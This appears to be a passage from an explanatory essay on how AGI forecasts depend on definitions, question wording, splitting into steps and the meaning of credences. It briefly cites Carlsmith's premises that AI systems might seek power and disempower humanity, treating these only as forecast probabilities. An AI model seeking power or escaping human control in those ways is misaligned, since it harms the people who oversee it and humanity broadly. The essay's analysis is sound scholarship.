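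However, scientific research and engineering are among the tasks that can qualify a system as APS. AI that outperformed the best humans at these tasks would presumably speed up work on whatever was still missing. So the definitions justify some gap, but a 40-point gap also requires believing that the remaining work will go slowly even with this help.

Something other than the definitions may explain part of the gap. The reviewers' first median for APS systems was within three points of the 65% in Carlsmith's report, which they had just read, so some of them may have stayed near his figure. The two final medians may also come from partly different groups of people.

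### What has to happen for AGI to exist

The best-known forecasts use definitions that differ in which work counts, how well and how cheaply AI must do it, and who decides.

| Source of the definition | Work that counts | Standard and cost | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | every task | better and cheaper than human workers | it becomes feasible |
| Zhang and colleagues, HLMI | over 90% of economically relevant tasks | better than the median person paid to do them | machines can do it collectively |
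| Future Fund | all human labor, or AI transforms the world as deeply | cheap | the substitution or transformation is possible or under way |
| Open Philanthropy | nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks | AI learns them quickly and affordably | such AI exists |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | better than a 90th-percentile professional, at up to five times the human cost | it is on the market and most panelists agree that it is AGI |
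| 2022 tournament | whatever the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts | none stated | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists |

Some of these differences should matter a great deal. AI that wrote software, ran companies and did science but couldn't fix a pipe might meet the 2026 panel's definition but would fail Open Philanthropy's. It could still meet the Future Fund's if it transformed the economy enough. A footnote to the panel's results describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, a higher standard than the 90th percentile in the question.

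Forecasts don't reliably follow these differences. AI that met the 2023 survey's definition of HLMI could do every task, not just the non-physical ones, so it would also meet the panel's definition of AGI, or nearly meet it. AGI as the panel defines it should therefore be more likely by any given date. But the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, while the panel's medians in 2026 imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The panel includes many economists and policy specialists, and its members could say that AGI may never come, which the curves fitted to the 2023 answers can't represent. Differences like these evidently outweighed the difference in difficulty between the two definitions.

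Zhang and colleagues asked most of their respondents about AI that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, rather than every task. The forecast date for a 50% chance was 2060. The 2016 survey, which used the stricter definition, gives 2058 when analyzed in the same way. The surveys were three years apart and had different respondents, so this isn't a controlled comparison. It is still odd that the easier target got a slightly later date, when switching between tasks and occupations in the question moves the forecast by 69 years.

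The 2022 tournament is a sharper test because its organizers asked overlapping groups several related questions. In a follow-up survey after it ended, they asked participants about AGI, defined almost as the Future Fund defined it. They also asked about "transformative AI", which they defined as any scenario in which world output in some year exceeds the highest earlier figure by more than 15%, and then about growth of that size without mentioning AI.

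| Median probability | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| AGI, by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| "Transformative AI" (growth above 15%), by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| Growth above 15% in some year, by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |

All three groups gave a higher probability to Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050 than to AGI existing by 2070. They may have expected him to apply a lower bar, for instance by counting a system as AGI when it reasons like a person, long before it replaces workers. If so, the estimates of the experts as a whole would imply at least a 20% chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 but the economic definition is still unmet in 2070. The comparison is rough, because only five AI experts and about 30 superforecasters answered the question about Bostrom.

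The last two rows describe the same growth, and the bottom row has the later deadline, 2100, so its probability should be at least as high as the one above it. Among the AI experts it was a third as high, which a difference in definition can't explain. In each group, as many people answered one question as the other, so if everyone had been consistent, the medians would have been in the right order. Calling the event "transformative AI" seems to have made it more believable.

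The results changed again when people were asked to agree or disagree with a statement rather than to give a probability. In the follow-up survey, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of 50% or more, but about 38% agreed that "AGI will arise within the next 50 years", which means by the end of 2072. For experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can't explain differences this large, so a figure for the share of experts who "expect AGI" within a period is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of question produced it.

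The same superforecasters gave what the tournament called advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. This gap is easier to defend, because a system could meet the tournament's criteria and still be unable to replace most workers. The criteria required a single system to answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, learn one old video game within 100 hours of play, and pass a two-hour test in which judges try to tell it from a human.

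Some forecasts don't define AGI. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), points out that it is the only one of the nine predictions without a definition. Each year's report includes grades for the previous year's predictions, so next autumn the graders will have to choose a meaning for AGI after they know what has happened.

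### Forecasts of what other people will say

When Bostrom or a panel decides whether AGI exists, forecasters have to predict the verdict, and their predictions are easily mistaken for the probability of the event itself. The Forecasting Research Institute made this mistake when it first reported a 23% chance of rapid progress. The figure was the share of votes that panelists expected the "rapid" scenario to receive. A footnote described it differently, as the probability that the panel would choose that scenario.

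In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal shows that the footnote's wording also requires a different answer. A panelist may give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expect the panel to choose that scenario with 90% probability if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The probability that the panel chooses rapid progress is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

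The best answer about the percentage of panelists depends on how the institute scores it. Under squared error, which the institute uses, the best answer is the average of the possible outcomes, which titotal puts at about 35% for a panelist with similar beliefs. Under absolute error, it would be the median, about 20%. Hardly anyone would work this out in the middle of a survey. The question was also three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and did not restate at the end what panelists had to estimate. One superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading it. Others probably did too, so nobody can convert the 23% back into a probability of rapid progress.

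Within a few weeks of Yarrow Bouchard's objection, the institute corrected the three passages that contained the error and made the same change in *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. It also agreed to add that the question was about which of three scenarios would match best, since reality might not match any of them well.

Ezra Karger of the institute replied that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that the error had no large effect on them. This is fair, and titotal accepted that one bad question out of 18 didn't discredit the rest. But that question was the closest to what most readers want to know. The institute had asked about votes because it can count them in 2030 and reward the panelists who predicted them accurately, whereas people may still disagree then about whether progress was rapid.

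A forecast of the panel's votes can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance and that the panel will recognize it gives the same answer as someone who thinks the panelists will pick at random between rapid and not rapid. titotal proposes asking for both a plain probability of rapid progress and a prediction of the panel's verdict. The institute can score the prediction, but nobody can score the probability.

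### Percentages or odds

The largest known effect of wording on AI forecasts comes from members of the public. In a survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament, 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 5% that humanity would go extinct by 2100. In a follow-up, the organizers asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "a 1-in-X chance", after showing them ten examples, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a lifetime risk of death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answer was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than 5%. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

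The organizers changed both the format and the examples, so the result doesn't show which mattered. They could test this by giving one group the same rare events as percentages and another group the 1-in-X format with only everyday examples.

They also didn't repeat the comparison with the tournament's experts and superforecasters. Grace and colleagues think their own respondents might show a similar but weaker effect, because AI researchers know the subject and work with numbers. As evidence against a strong effect, they note that respondents who had thought more about the risks of AI gave higher estimates of catastrophe. If high estimates came from people unused to thinking about small probabilities, these respondents should have given lower ones. This is only suggestive, since people who are already worried about AI probably also think about it more.

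Even a strong effect among experts would matter little for estimates of AGI by 2043 or 2070, because most of those lie between 10% and 80%, and people find "1 in 5" about as easy to understand as 20%. The experiment casts doubt on much smaller figures, such as the superforecasters' 3.8% for transformative AI by 2070 or their 1% for Bostrom affirming AGI by 2030. On a percentage scale, 1% is the lowest whole number above zero, so people may write it for anything they consider very unlikely.

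### Three possible mechanisms

Psychologists have several explanations for why answers depend on wording, and three of them bear on AGI. The first is anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just seen, even an irrelevant one. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. In the surveys about AI, the lightning example, Carlsmith's 65% and the years in a fixed-years question could all act as anchors.

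The second is a tendency to start from an even split between the options. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that people then adjust too little for what they know about each option. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even experts in decision analysis showed it. A question about 10, 20 and 40 years creates four options, the last being "later or never". An even split gives each option 25%, which makes the chance of HLMI within 20 years 50%. A question with one deadline has only two options, so the same bias pulls answers towards 50% for that deadline.

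Fixed-years questions produce later dates than fixed-probabilities questions, but a tendency to answer with an even split can't be the main reason. An even split puts the 50% point 20 years away, and respondents in the fixed-years half of the 2023 survey put it 34 years away, so that tendency would have made their dates earlier. A more likely reason is that asking when the probability will reach 90% presupposes that it will. Doubters have to write "never" to reject that premise, whereas in a fixed-years question they can write low numbers.

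The panel's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress is more prone to the bias because it had no option for progress slower than "slow". In the "slow" scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Bouchard argued that many experts would have called even this unlikely by 2030 if the institute had asked about it alone. Others thought AI had already reached that level.

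The third mechanism is that an event seems more probable when people consider its components separately, as Tversky and Derek Koehler found. Their subjects gave a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes one by one, the estimates added up to 73%. A list of routes to AGI could raise a forecast in the same way, and a list of obstacles could lower it. The questions about surgeons and truck drivers may work as a list of obstacles, because each occupation is another job that might not be automated.

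The randomized comparisons of fixed years and fixed probabilities show that the format of an AGI question matters, but they don't isolate any of these mechanisms. To test the even split, a survey could ask one random group about 10, 20 and 40 years and another about 20, 40 and 80. If people start from an even split, the second group will give a lower probability for 20 years. Two existing surveys came close to this test by accident. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked most of their respondents about 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked about 10, 20 and 40, repeating an old mistake to stay consistent with earlier surveys. But the two surveys also defined HLMI differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the years.

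The closest thing to a test of the third mechanism concerns extinction rather than dates. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. They asked others how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control AI. The second event is part of the first, so it can't be more probable. Yet 51% of respondents gave the narrower event more than a 10% chance, compared with 47% for the broader one. Tversky and Koehler would predict a difference in this direction, but with 661 and 1,321 respondents it could easily be chance. In another comparison, the team added one more example to a description of AI safety research before asking how much priority such research deserved, and the answers didn't change.

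## What happens when the forecast is split into steps?

A forecaster can estimate the probability of AGI directly, as a single event, or list everything that has to happen first, estimate the probability of each step and multiply them together. The second method usually produces a much lower figure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used it in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry for Open Philanthropy's contest, and arrived at 0.4%. The lowest probability given by any of the contest's judges was about 10%.

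At the time, Ari Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had done well in several forecasting tournaments. Both expected AI to change work drastically within 20 years. But they read the contest's definition of AGI strictly, requiring it to do physical work as well and setting the cost of human labor at $25 an hour. A superhuman system that costs more than that doesn't count, and neither does a cheap one that can't do many ordinary jobs. Sanders thought AGI in these weaker senses was much more likely by 2043.

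They named ten necessary steps. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Probability | A reason it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms for AGI | 60% | Easier problems are taking longer than 20 years |
| AGI learns faster than humans do | 40% | Some skills need slow feedback from the real world |
| Doing one person's work costs under $25 an hour | 16% | Matching a brain may take enormous computing power |
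| Good, cheap robots exist in large numbers | 60% | Existing robot bodies can't do most jobs |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | Factories and power plants take years to build |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | Governments may restrict AI as it nears AGI |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | An early, expensive AGI might warn people to slow down |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | China might invade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made |
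| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | Somebody might engineer one |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | A severe one has about a 10% chance of happening in 20 years |

The probabilities for the five technical steps multiply to 1.1% and those for the five steps about disruptions to 38%, so the technical steps lower the forecast much more. The ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58%. That mean would have to be 79% for the product to reach 10%, and 85% for it to reach Beckstead's 20%.

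The lowest figure, 16%, depends on a comparison with biology. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ computer operations per second, and that an early AGI might need from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵. They then estimated how likely it was that chips would be cheap enough. When a critic objected that the brain estimate was much too high, Sanders said he could easily be persuaded to lower it somewhat. Lowering it by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to this step's probability, but the final estimate would still be below 1%.

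Sanders pointed out that many intelligent people would operate robots remotely for a dollar an hour, yet companies rarely hire them to do it. This suggests that robot bodies are a bottleneck, and that better AI alone wouldn't automate physical work.

### The rule and how it goes wrong

The multiplication itself is sound. For any four events,

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

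The steps don't have to be independent, but each probability after the first has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. In practice, this makes a large difference to the final estimate.

Suppose AGI requires five steps, and a forecaster gives each a 50% chance when considering it alone. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Now suppose that a hidden cause affects all of them, for example whether AI turns out to be good at AI research. There is a 50% chance that it is. If so, each step has a 90% chance, and otherwise each has a 10% chance. Every step still has a 50% chance when considered alone, but the chance that all five succeed is

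0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 0.295, or about 30%.

Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the same answer. Success at the first step raises the probability of the favorable case from 50% to 90%, so the second step has an 82% chance of success (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The third has an 89% chance, and the last two have about 90% each. A forecaster who sees that the steps are related but raises the later probabilities only to 66% gets 9%, less than a third of the right answer.

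Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination for president and gave him a 50% chance at each, which implies 1.6% overall. After Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put his chances at about 75%. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that Silver had pictured the later stages as they looked at the start. A Trump who had already won a string of primaries would have been a much stronger candidate than Silver had pictured.

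People also avoid probabilities near 100%. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that the markets' 75% required something like an 80% chance that Trump would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then get through the convention. Those figures would have sounded overconfident to many people, especially those who had read about the dangers of overconfidence. But a forecaster who never gives any step more than a 90% chance can't give an event that requires ten steps more than a 35% chance, however likely it is.

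The third error is to treat a step as necessary when AGI could arrive without it. The formula gives the probability that all the listed steps happen, which equals the probability of AGI only if every step is necessary.

### Do these objections apply to the 0.4%?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this criticism and conceded that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. They warned against two errors, which were failing to fully assume that earlier steps had succeeded when estimating later ones, and leaving out other routes to AGI. They believed they had avoided both. For instance, they put chips and power at 46%, far higher than they would have without assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded.

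They also thought that success at some steps could make others less likely, because a world close to AGI has a higher risk of war, regulation and engineered pandemics than other worlds. This is a fair complication for the hidden-cause example, in which success at one step always makes the rest more likely.

Critics still thought some of the estimates didn't fully account for the earlier steps having succeeded. One argued that if the world has massively expanded chip production, Taiwan probably matters less than it did in 2023, so a war there would do less damage to AI. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the paper's odds might be too closely tied to where chips were being made at the time. Another reader thought a depression would be much less likely to stop AI if AI were already doing a large share of the work, because investors would be keener to fund it than almost anything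 else.

Another critic said that some of the steps were unclear, such as whether "algorithms for AGI" exist if they would only work on a computer a million times larger than any in existence. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and smarter AI can manage with clumsier robots. When one factor can make up for another, it is wrong to require each of them to meet its own threshold. The critic gave the example of adding up five independent scores, each equally likely to be above or below its average. The total has a 50% chance of being above average, but there is only a 3% chance that all five scores are.

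Sanders replied that the paper multiplies conditional probabilities, which are higher than the probability of each step on its own. This answers the objection that the paper ignored dependence between the steps, but not the objection about trade-offs. If the fifth score is low and the other four are high, the total can still be above average, so requiring all five to be high gives the wrong answer even when the arithmetic is right. His reply about chips was better, because the paper averages over a wide range of possible computing needs rather than assuming one fixed requirement.

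The list is also lopsided, with five steps for disruptions that could delay AGI but none for surprises that could bring it forward. One reader proposed adding three: an international race, an economic boom that pours money into AI, and an expensive superintelligence that makes the missing scientific breakthroughs. If each has a 5% chance of producing AGI by 2043 when it would otherwise have come later, the overall probability rises from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, it rises to about 3%. Sanders agreed that including such scenarios was very reasonable and led to much higher numbers.

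This objection is the most damaging because it uses the paper's own estimates for everything else. The 5% is generous, though, because by those estimates most scenarios that miss the deadline miss it by a long way. A surprise would have to bring AGI forward by decades to change the outcome. By contrast, a disruption only has to delay a scenario that was barely on schedule.

Some readers rejected the definition instead. The contest's organizers cared about AGI mainly because it might be dangerous, and a superhuman system can be dangerous even if it costs $1,000 an hour to run and has no robots. Dropping the steps for cost and robots raises the product to 4%, and dropping chips and power as well raises it to 9%. These figures are for a different outcome, but they show how much of the gap between 0.4% and other forecasts could come from the definition.

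Sanders thought the largest disagreement was about how much AI would speed up its own development. He argued that even AI that did half of an AI company's work would only let 400 employees do the work of 800, and that progress would then depend on computing power and on whatever AI was still bad at. His critic expected automated research to make the remaining steps all happen sooner. If the critic is right, automated research acts like the hidden cause in the example, and most of the later probabilities are too low.

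### The steps in late 2026

All ten steps have a deadline of 2043, so their outcomes aren't known yet, but a reader can change any probability that now looks wrong. Treating the first two steps as certain raises the overall probability to 1.7%, and also treating the $25-an-hour step as certain raises it to 10%. AI has advanced fastest at work done on a computer, which mainly affects those three steps. They are still incomplete by the paper's standard, which requires AI that can learn nearly every human job. Sanders gave teaching children to swim as an example of a hard one.

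A reader who treats the steps about software and the cost of running it as certain still gets only 10%, because the other seven steps concern robots, factories, power plants, politics and disasters. Whether those seven probabilities should stay the same depends on the argument about self-improvement. Someone who becomes certain of cheap AI with human-level skills has a strong reason to raise the estimate for robots as well.

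In 2023 Sanders also described how progress in self-driving cars would affect his forecast for AGI. If driverless taxis were widespread in the United States by 2030 but still rare elsewhere, that would fit his expectations. Continued trouble with unusual situations would lower his forecast, and rapid expansion into countries with unfamiliar roads and signs would raise it a lot. By late 2026, with three years left, Waymo was running driverless taxis in several American cities, which so far looks close to what Sanders expected.

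Sanders expected the probability to rise for later dates. He guessed about 3% for 2053, because ten extra years would leave more time to build factories, collect training data and recover from setbacks. The paper gives AGI a 41% chance by 2100. Its estimate for 2043 is one-fiftieth of Beckstead's, but its estimate for 2100 is only about a third lower than his.

### The case for using steps

Someone who directly estimates "20% by 2043" may never have thought about robots or electricity, and the estimate gives critics no specific assumption to dispute. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders split their forecast into ten steps, so anyone who disagreed could say which step was wrong and calculate how much it changed the result. Sanders repeatedly asked critics for their own ten numbers, but most preferred to reject the framework.

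Steps also counter a bias in the opposite direction, the conjunction fallacy. People often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable. Readers of a vivid account of how AGI arrives by 2043 may overlook that it depends on cheap chips and peace in Taiwan. Listing the necessary conditions makes readers notice them.

Kaufman adds that businesses routinely estimate sales this way. They estimate what share of visitors will click, then what share of those will fill in a form, and so on to the final purchase. The results aren't perfect, but they are much better than guessing the final share directly. He wanted to see more examples before deciding whether the method usually helps or hurts. A business can measure how many people pass each stage, but AGI forecasters have no past cases showing how often robots get built once the algorithms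 for AGI exist.

Sanders also denied that 0.4% was overconfident. He argued that none of the ten estimates is extreme, and that their product is small because so much is uncertain. Someone who says 50% overall has to be very sure of nearly every step. This is right if all ten steps are necessary, but if some aren't, AGI could still arrive by another route when one of those fails.

Splitting can inflate a probability too. Suppose a forecaster lists ten routes to AGI by 2043 and gives each a 5% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40%, but if they all depend on the same breakthrough, that chance may be little more than 5%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines a related problem in a model of catastrophe where disaster strikes only if several layers of protection all fail. Grossi argues that a person with no idea how strong the layers are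 should think disaster more likely than it first appears, because of how the layers are related.

### A product and a direct estimate from the same group

The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Good Judgment gave probabilities for each of his six premises and also for all six together, which allows a rare comparison. Each premise's probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

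| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
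| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% |
| Estimate for all six together | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' direct estimate is five times the product of their medians, a gap in the direction expected from the multiple-stage fallacy. Their survey included a question on whether the product of their own estimates differed from the probability they would have given directly.

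But the gap could exist even if every forecaster had reasoned perfectly, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two steps. One says 10% and 90%, another says 90% and 10%, and the third says 10% for both. Their products are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median product is 9%. But the median for each step is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%, one ninth as large.

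The product of the medians can also be higher than the median product. If the last person says 50% for both steps, the product of the medians is 25%, but the median product is still 9%. To test for the fallacy, an analyst should therefore compare each forecaster's product with that forecaster's direct estimate before taking a median.

The direct estimate may be less accurate than the one calculated from steps. If some forecasters wrote 1% only to mean "very unlikely", the direct estimate is too high, and splitting the forecast into steps made it more accurate.

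The group also gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, if AGI came by 2070. Multiplying this by their 40% chance of AGI by 2070 gives 2.4%. Part of the difference from 1% must come from the extra 130 years and the different definition of the systems involved. Still, the same group's answers can give 0.2%, 1% or 2.4%, depending on how the question is divided.

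### Distributions in place of single numbers

Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, one of the contest's winning essays, replaces the single probability for each step with a range of values. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is 1.6%, and he thinks the risk in our world is more likely than not below 3%. He argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude.

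Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe requires three steps. Each step has a true chance of either 10% or 90%, with equal probability and independently of the others. The overall chance is then 73% in one case out of eight, 8% in three, 0.9% in three and 0.1% in one. The average is 12.5%, although the risk is below 10% in seven cases out of eight. Bates concludes that funders should spend much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. That is useful advice, but someone who has to bet now, without knowing which case is real, should still use 12.5%.

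If the hidden cause puts all three steps at 10% or all three at 90%, the average rises from 12.5% to 36.5%, although the range for each step is the same. Replacing numbers with distributions therefore doesn't remove the problem of conditioning, because a forecaster still has to decide how far the uncertainties move together. Bates also warned that his most striking results hold only under quite specific assumptions about the structure of the model.

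## What does a stated 20% mean?

Beckstead meant his 20% for AGI by 2043 as fair betting odds. At those odds, he would be roughly indifferent between betting on it and betting against it.

Imagine a ticket that pays $100 if AGI exists by January 1, 2043, and nothing otherwise. To someone with a credence of 20%, it is worth 0.2 × $100, or $20, so that person should be willing to buy it for $15 or sell it for $25. The credence also restricts the prices of other tickets. One that pays if AGI has not arrived by 2043 must be worth $80. One that pays if AGI arrives by 2100 must be worth at least $20, because it wins whenever the 2043 ticket does. If Beckstead valued the 2100 ticket at only $15, a trader could buy it from him at that price, sell him the 2043 ticket for $20, and gain at least $5 whatever happened. (His actual credence of 60% makes it worth $60.)

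Beckstead's credence of 20% doesn't rule AGI out, so its arrival in 2035 wouldn't prove him wrong. Checking his judgment would require many claims to which he had given 20%, about a fifth of which should come true. A single outcome can still be evidence for one forecast over another. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave AGI by 2043 a probability of 0.4%. If we ignore their stricter definition, its arrival by then would be 50 times as probable on Beckstead's figure as on theirs. Its absence would be only about 1.2 times as probable on their figure as on his, so it would hardly help anyone choose between the two.

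### Why real bets are a poor test

A real ticket would sell for much less than $20, because the payment is far off and money may be worth less in a world with AGI. At 5% interest, a buyer with a credence of 20% should pay only about $9 at the end of 2026. If the buyer also expects AGI to halve the value of a dollar, the price falls to about $4.60, which is what a buyer with a credence of 10% would pay without expecting that loss of value. Bettors can avoid part of this problem by having the skeptic pay up front and the believer repay a larger sum in 2043 if AGI hasn't arrived. But the skeptic has to trust that the believer will be able and willing to pay in 16 years.

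The definition of AGI makes a bet on it even harder to settle. Beckstead counted human extinction caused by AI as a case of AGI arriving, but nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. He also warned that economic output might stop being a useful measure if events became strange enough, and asked people to consider "the overall level of weirdness" instead. Two bettors could easily disagree about whether that level had been reached.

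A bet also reveals a credence clearly only if making it doesn't affect the outcome. Adam Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, gives the example of a baseball player who bets on a World Series he is playing in. A large funder of AI work and a researcher at an AI company are in a similar position. Even publishing a forecast may affect the result. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts draw money and talent into AI, which may bring AGI sooner.

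The betting odds are therefore best understood as a thought experiment that assumes an honest judge, prompt payment and money that keeps its value. They express how strongly a person believes something, so that the person can use that belief to make decisions.

### Two people at 20%

Suppose Ana has one model of AI progress, which gives AGI by 2043 a 20% chance. Ben has two models that he finds equally believable. In one, robots and factories are bottlenecks, and the chance is 5%. In the other, automated research removes those bottlenecks, and the chance is 35%. His credence is therefore also 20% (0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 35%), and he and Ana would pay the same price for a ticket that pays out if AGI arrives by 2043.

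Now Ana and Ben both learn something that is four times as probable under Ben's 35% model as under his 5% model. His weights on the 5% and 35% models change from 50% each to 20% and 80%, and his credence rises to 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 35%, or 29%. Ana stays at 20%, assuming the news has no bearing on her model. If the news had favored the 5% model by the same factor, Ben would have dropped to 11%.

Beckstead was more like Ben. He blended several models, and he wrote that he stood by the resulting distribution more than by any particular derivation of it. Evidence favoring the 5% model by 5 to 1 would bring Ben down to 10%, the lower threshold for a $500,000 prize that Beckstead offered. But no evidence about which of Ben's two models is right could bring him up to 45%, the upper threshold, because both give lower probabilities. An entrant would have to give Ben a new model or show that the 35%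 was too low.

Philosophers call a credence resilient if new evidence would move it only a little. The term goes back to Brian Skyrms's work in the 1970s. Ana's 20% is more resilient than Ben's against this piece of news, though an argument that undermined her whole model could move it much further. A credence can be resilient even with little evidence behind it. Elga describes a biased coin that has landed heads in 83% of thousands of tosses. An 83% credence that the next toss will land heads is resilient because so much evidence supports it. He also asks whether the number of people born in 1984 was even. Almost nobody has any evidence about this, but a 50% credence is just as resilient because nobody is likely to learn anything that would change it.

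Most estimates about advanced AI are less resilient than that. Carlsmith wrote in his report that his central estimate of the risk varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. The organizer of Samotsvety's 2022 forecast put the probability of transformative AI by 2100 at 80%, and said that more thought could move him anywhere from 60% to 90%. If he reasons consistently, his possible later estimates must average 80%, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is, so he must think a small rise more likely than a large fall.

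### An exact number or a range

Ben could report his state of mind by giving an exact credence and saying how far it might move, for example that he is at 20% but expects a month of study to shift him about nine points either way. An exact figure is more informative than "roughly 20%" or "fairly unlikely", which critics of false precision would prefer. Readers interpret such words very differently, and rounding discards information. In forecasting tournaments, rounding superforecasters' answers to the nearest 10% made them measurably less accurate. Rounding errors also grow when someone multiplies several estimates. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had rounded just two of their ten steps, 16% to 20% and 46% to 50%, their final probability would have risen by more than a third.

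Some philosophers object to exact credences because they think the evidence may not support any exact number, however carefully a person considers it. Elga, who disagrees with them, quotes John Maynard Keynes's list of matters for which there is no scientific basis for a probability, including the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. AGI by 2043 would fit on that list.

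The philosopher James Joyce is a leading defender of imprecise credences. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, explains his approach by comparing a person's state of belief to a committee whose members each have a different set of exact probabilities. The person believes only what all the members agree on. Suppose Cleo accepts both of Ben's models but sees no basis for weighting them, even equally. Her credence in AGI by 2043 is then the whole range from 5% to 35%. She is confident that AGI by then is less likely than not, since the whole committee agrees on that, but she has no view on whether $20 is too much for the ticket.

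Joyce argues that exact credences commit people to opinions they have no grounds for. If a coin comes from a factory that makes coins with every possible bias, someone who treats all biases as equally probable gives heads a 50% chance, which seems modest. But that person must also put the chance of getting between 40 and 60 heads in 100 tosses at almost exactly 21%, despite knowing nothing about the coin. In the same way, a complete set of exact credences about AGI would determine a probability for every year and a response to every possible piece of news, and hardly any forecaster has worked these out.

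Elga's main objection is that imprecise credences let people turn down free money. Suppose somebody tells Cleo about two bets, then offers them to her one after the other.

| | AGI by 2043 | No AGI by 2043 | Worth taking if the credence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet against AGI | lose $75 | win $25 | below 25% |
| Bet on AGI | win $85 | lose $15 | above 15% |
| Both bets | win $10 | win $10 | anything |

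Cleo's committee splits on each bet, so on the most natural reading of her view she may refuse either of them. But if she refuses both, she gives up a certain $10. Anyone with an exact credence would accept at least one, because every exact credence is below 25% or above 15%. Cleo could instead bet as if her credence were 20%, the midpoint of her range. But then her evidence would fix an exact price for the ticket, and the range would serve no purpose. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person has exact credences. He doesn't claim that everyone with the same evidence must have the same ones, so on his view Open Philanthropy's judges could all have been reasonable with credences anywhere from 10% to 45%.

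Some defenders of imprecise credences, such as Isaac Levi, accept that a rational person may refuse both bets. Sarah Moss goes further in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), arguing that our intuitions about choices made over time are evidence for imprecise credences.

Carr instead objects that ranges are as arbitrary as points. If the evidence is too vague to support 20% rather than 21%, it is also too vague to support a range that ends at 35% rather than 36%. She proposes that people keep exact credences but be uncertain about which credence the evidence supports. This is close to giving a number along with its resilience.

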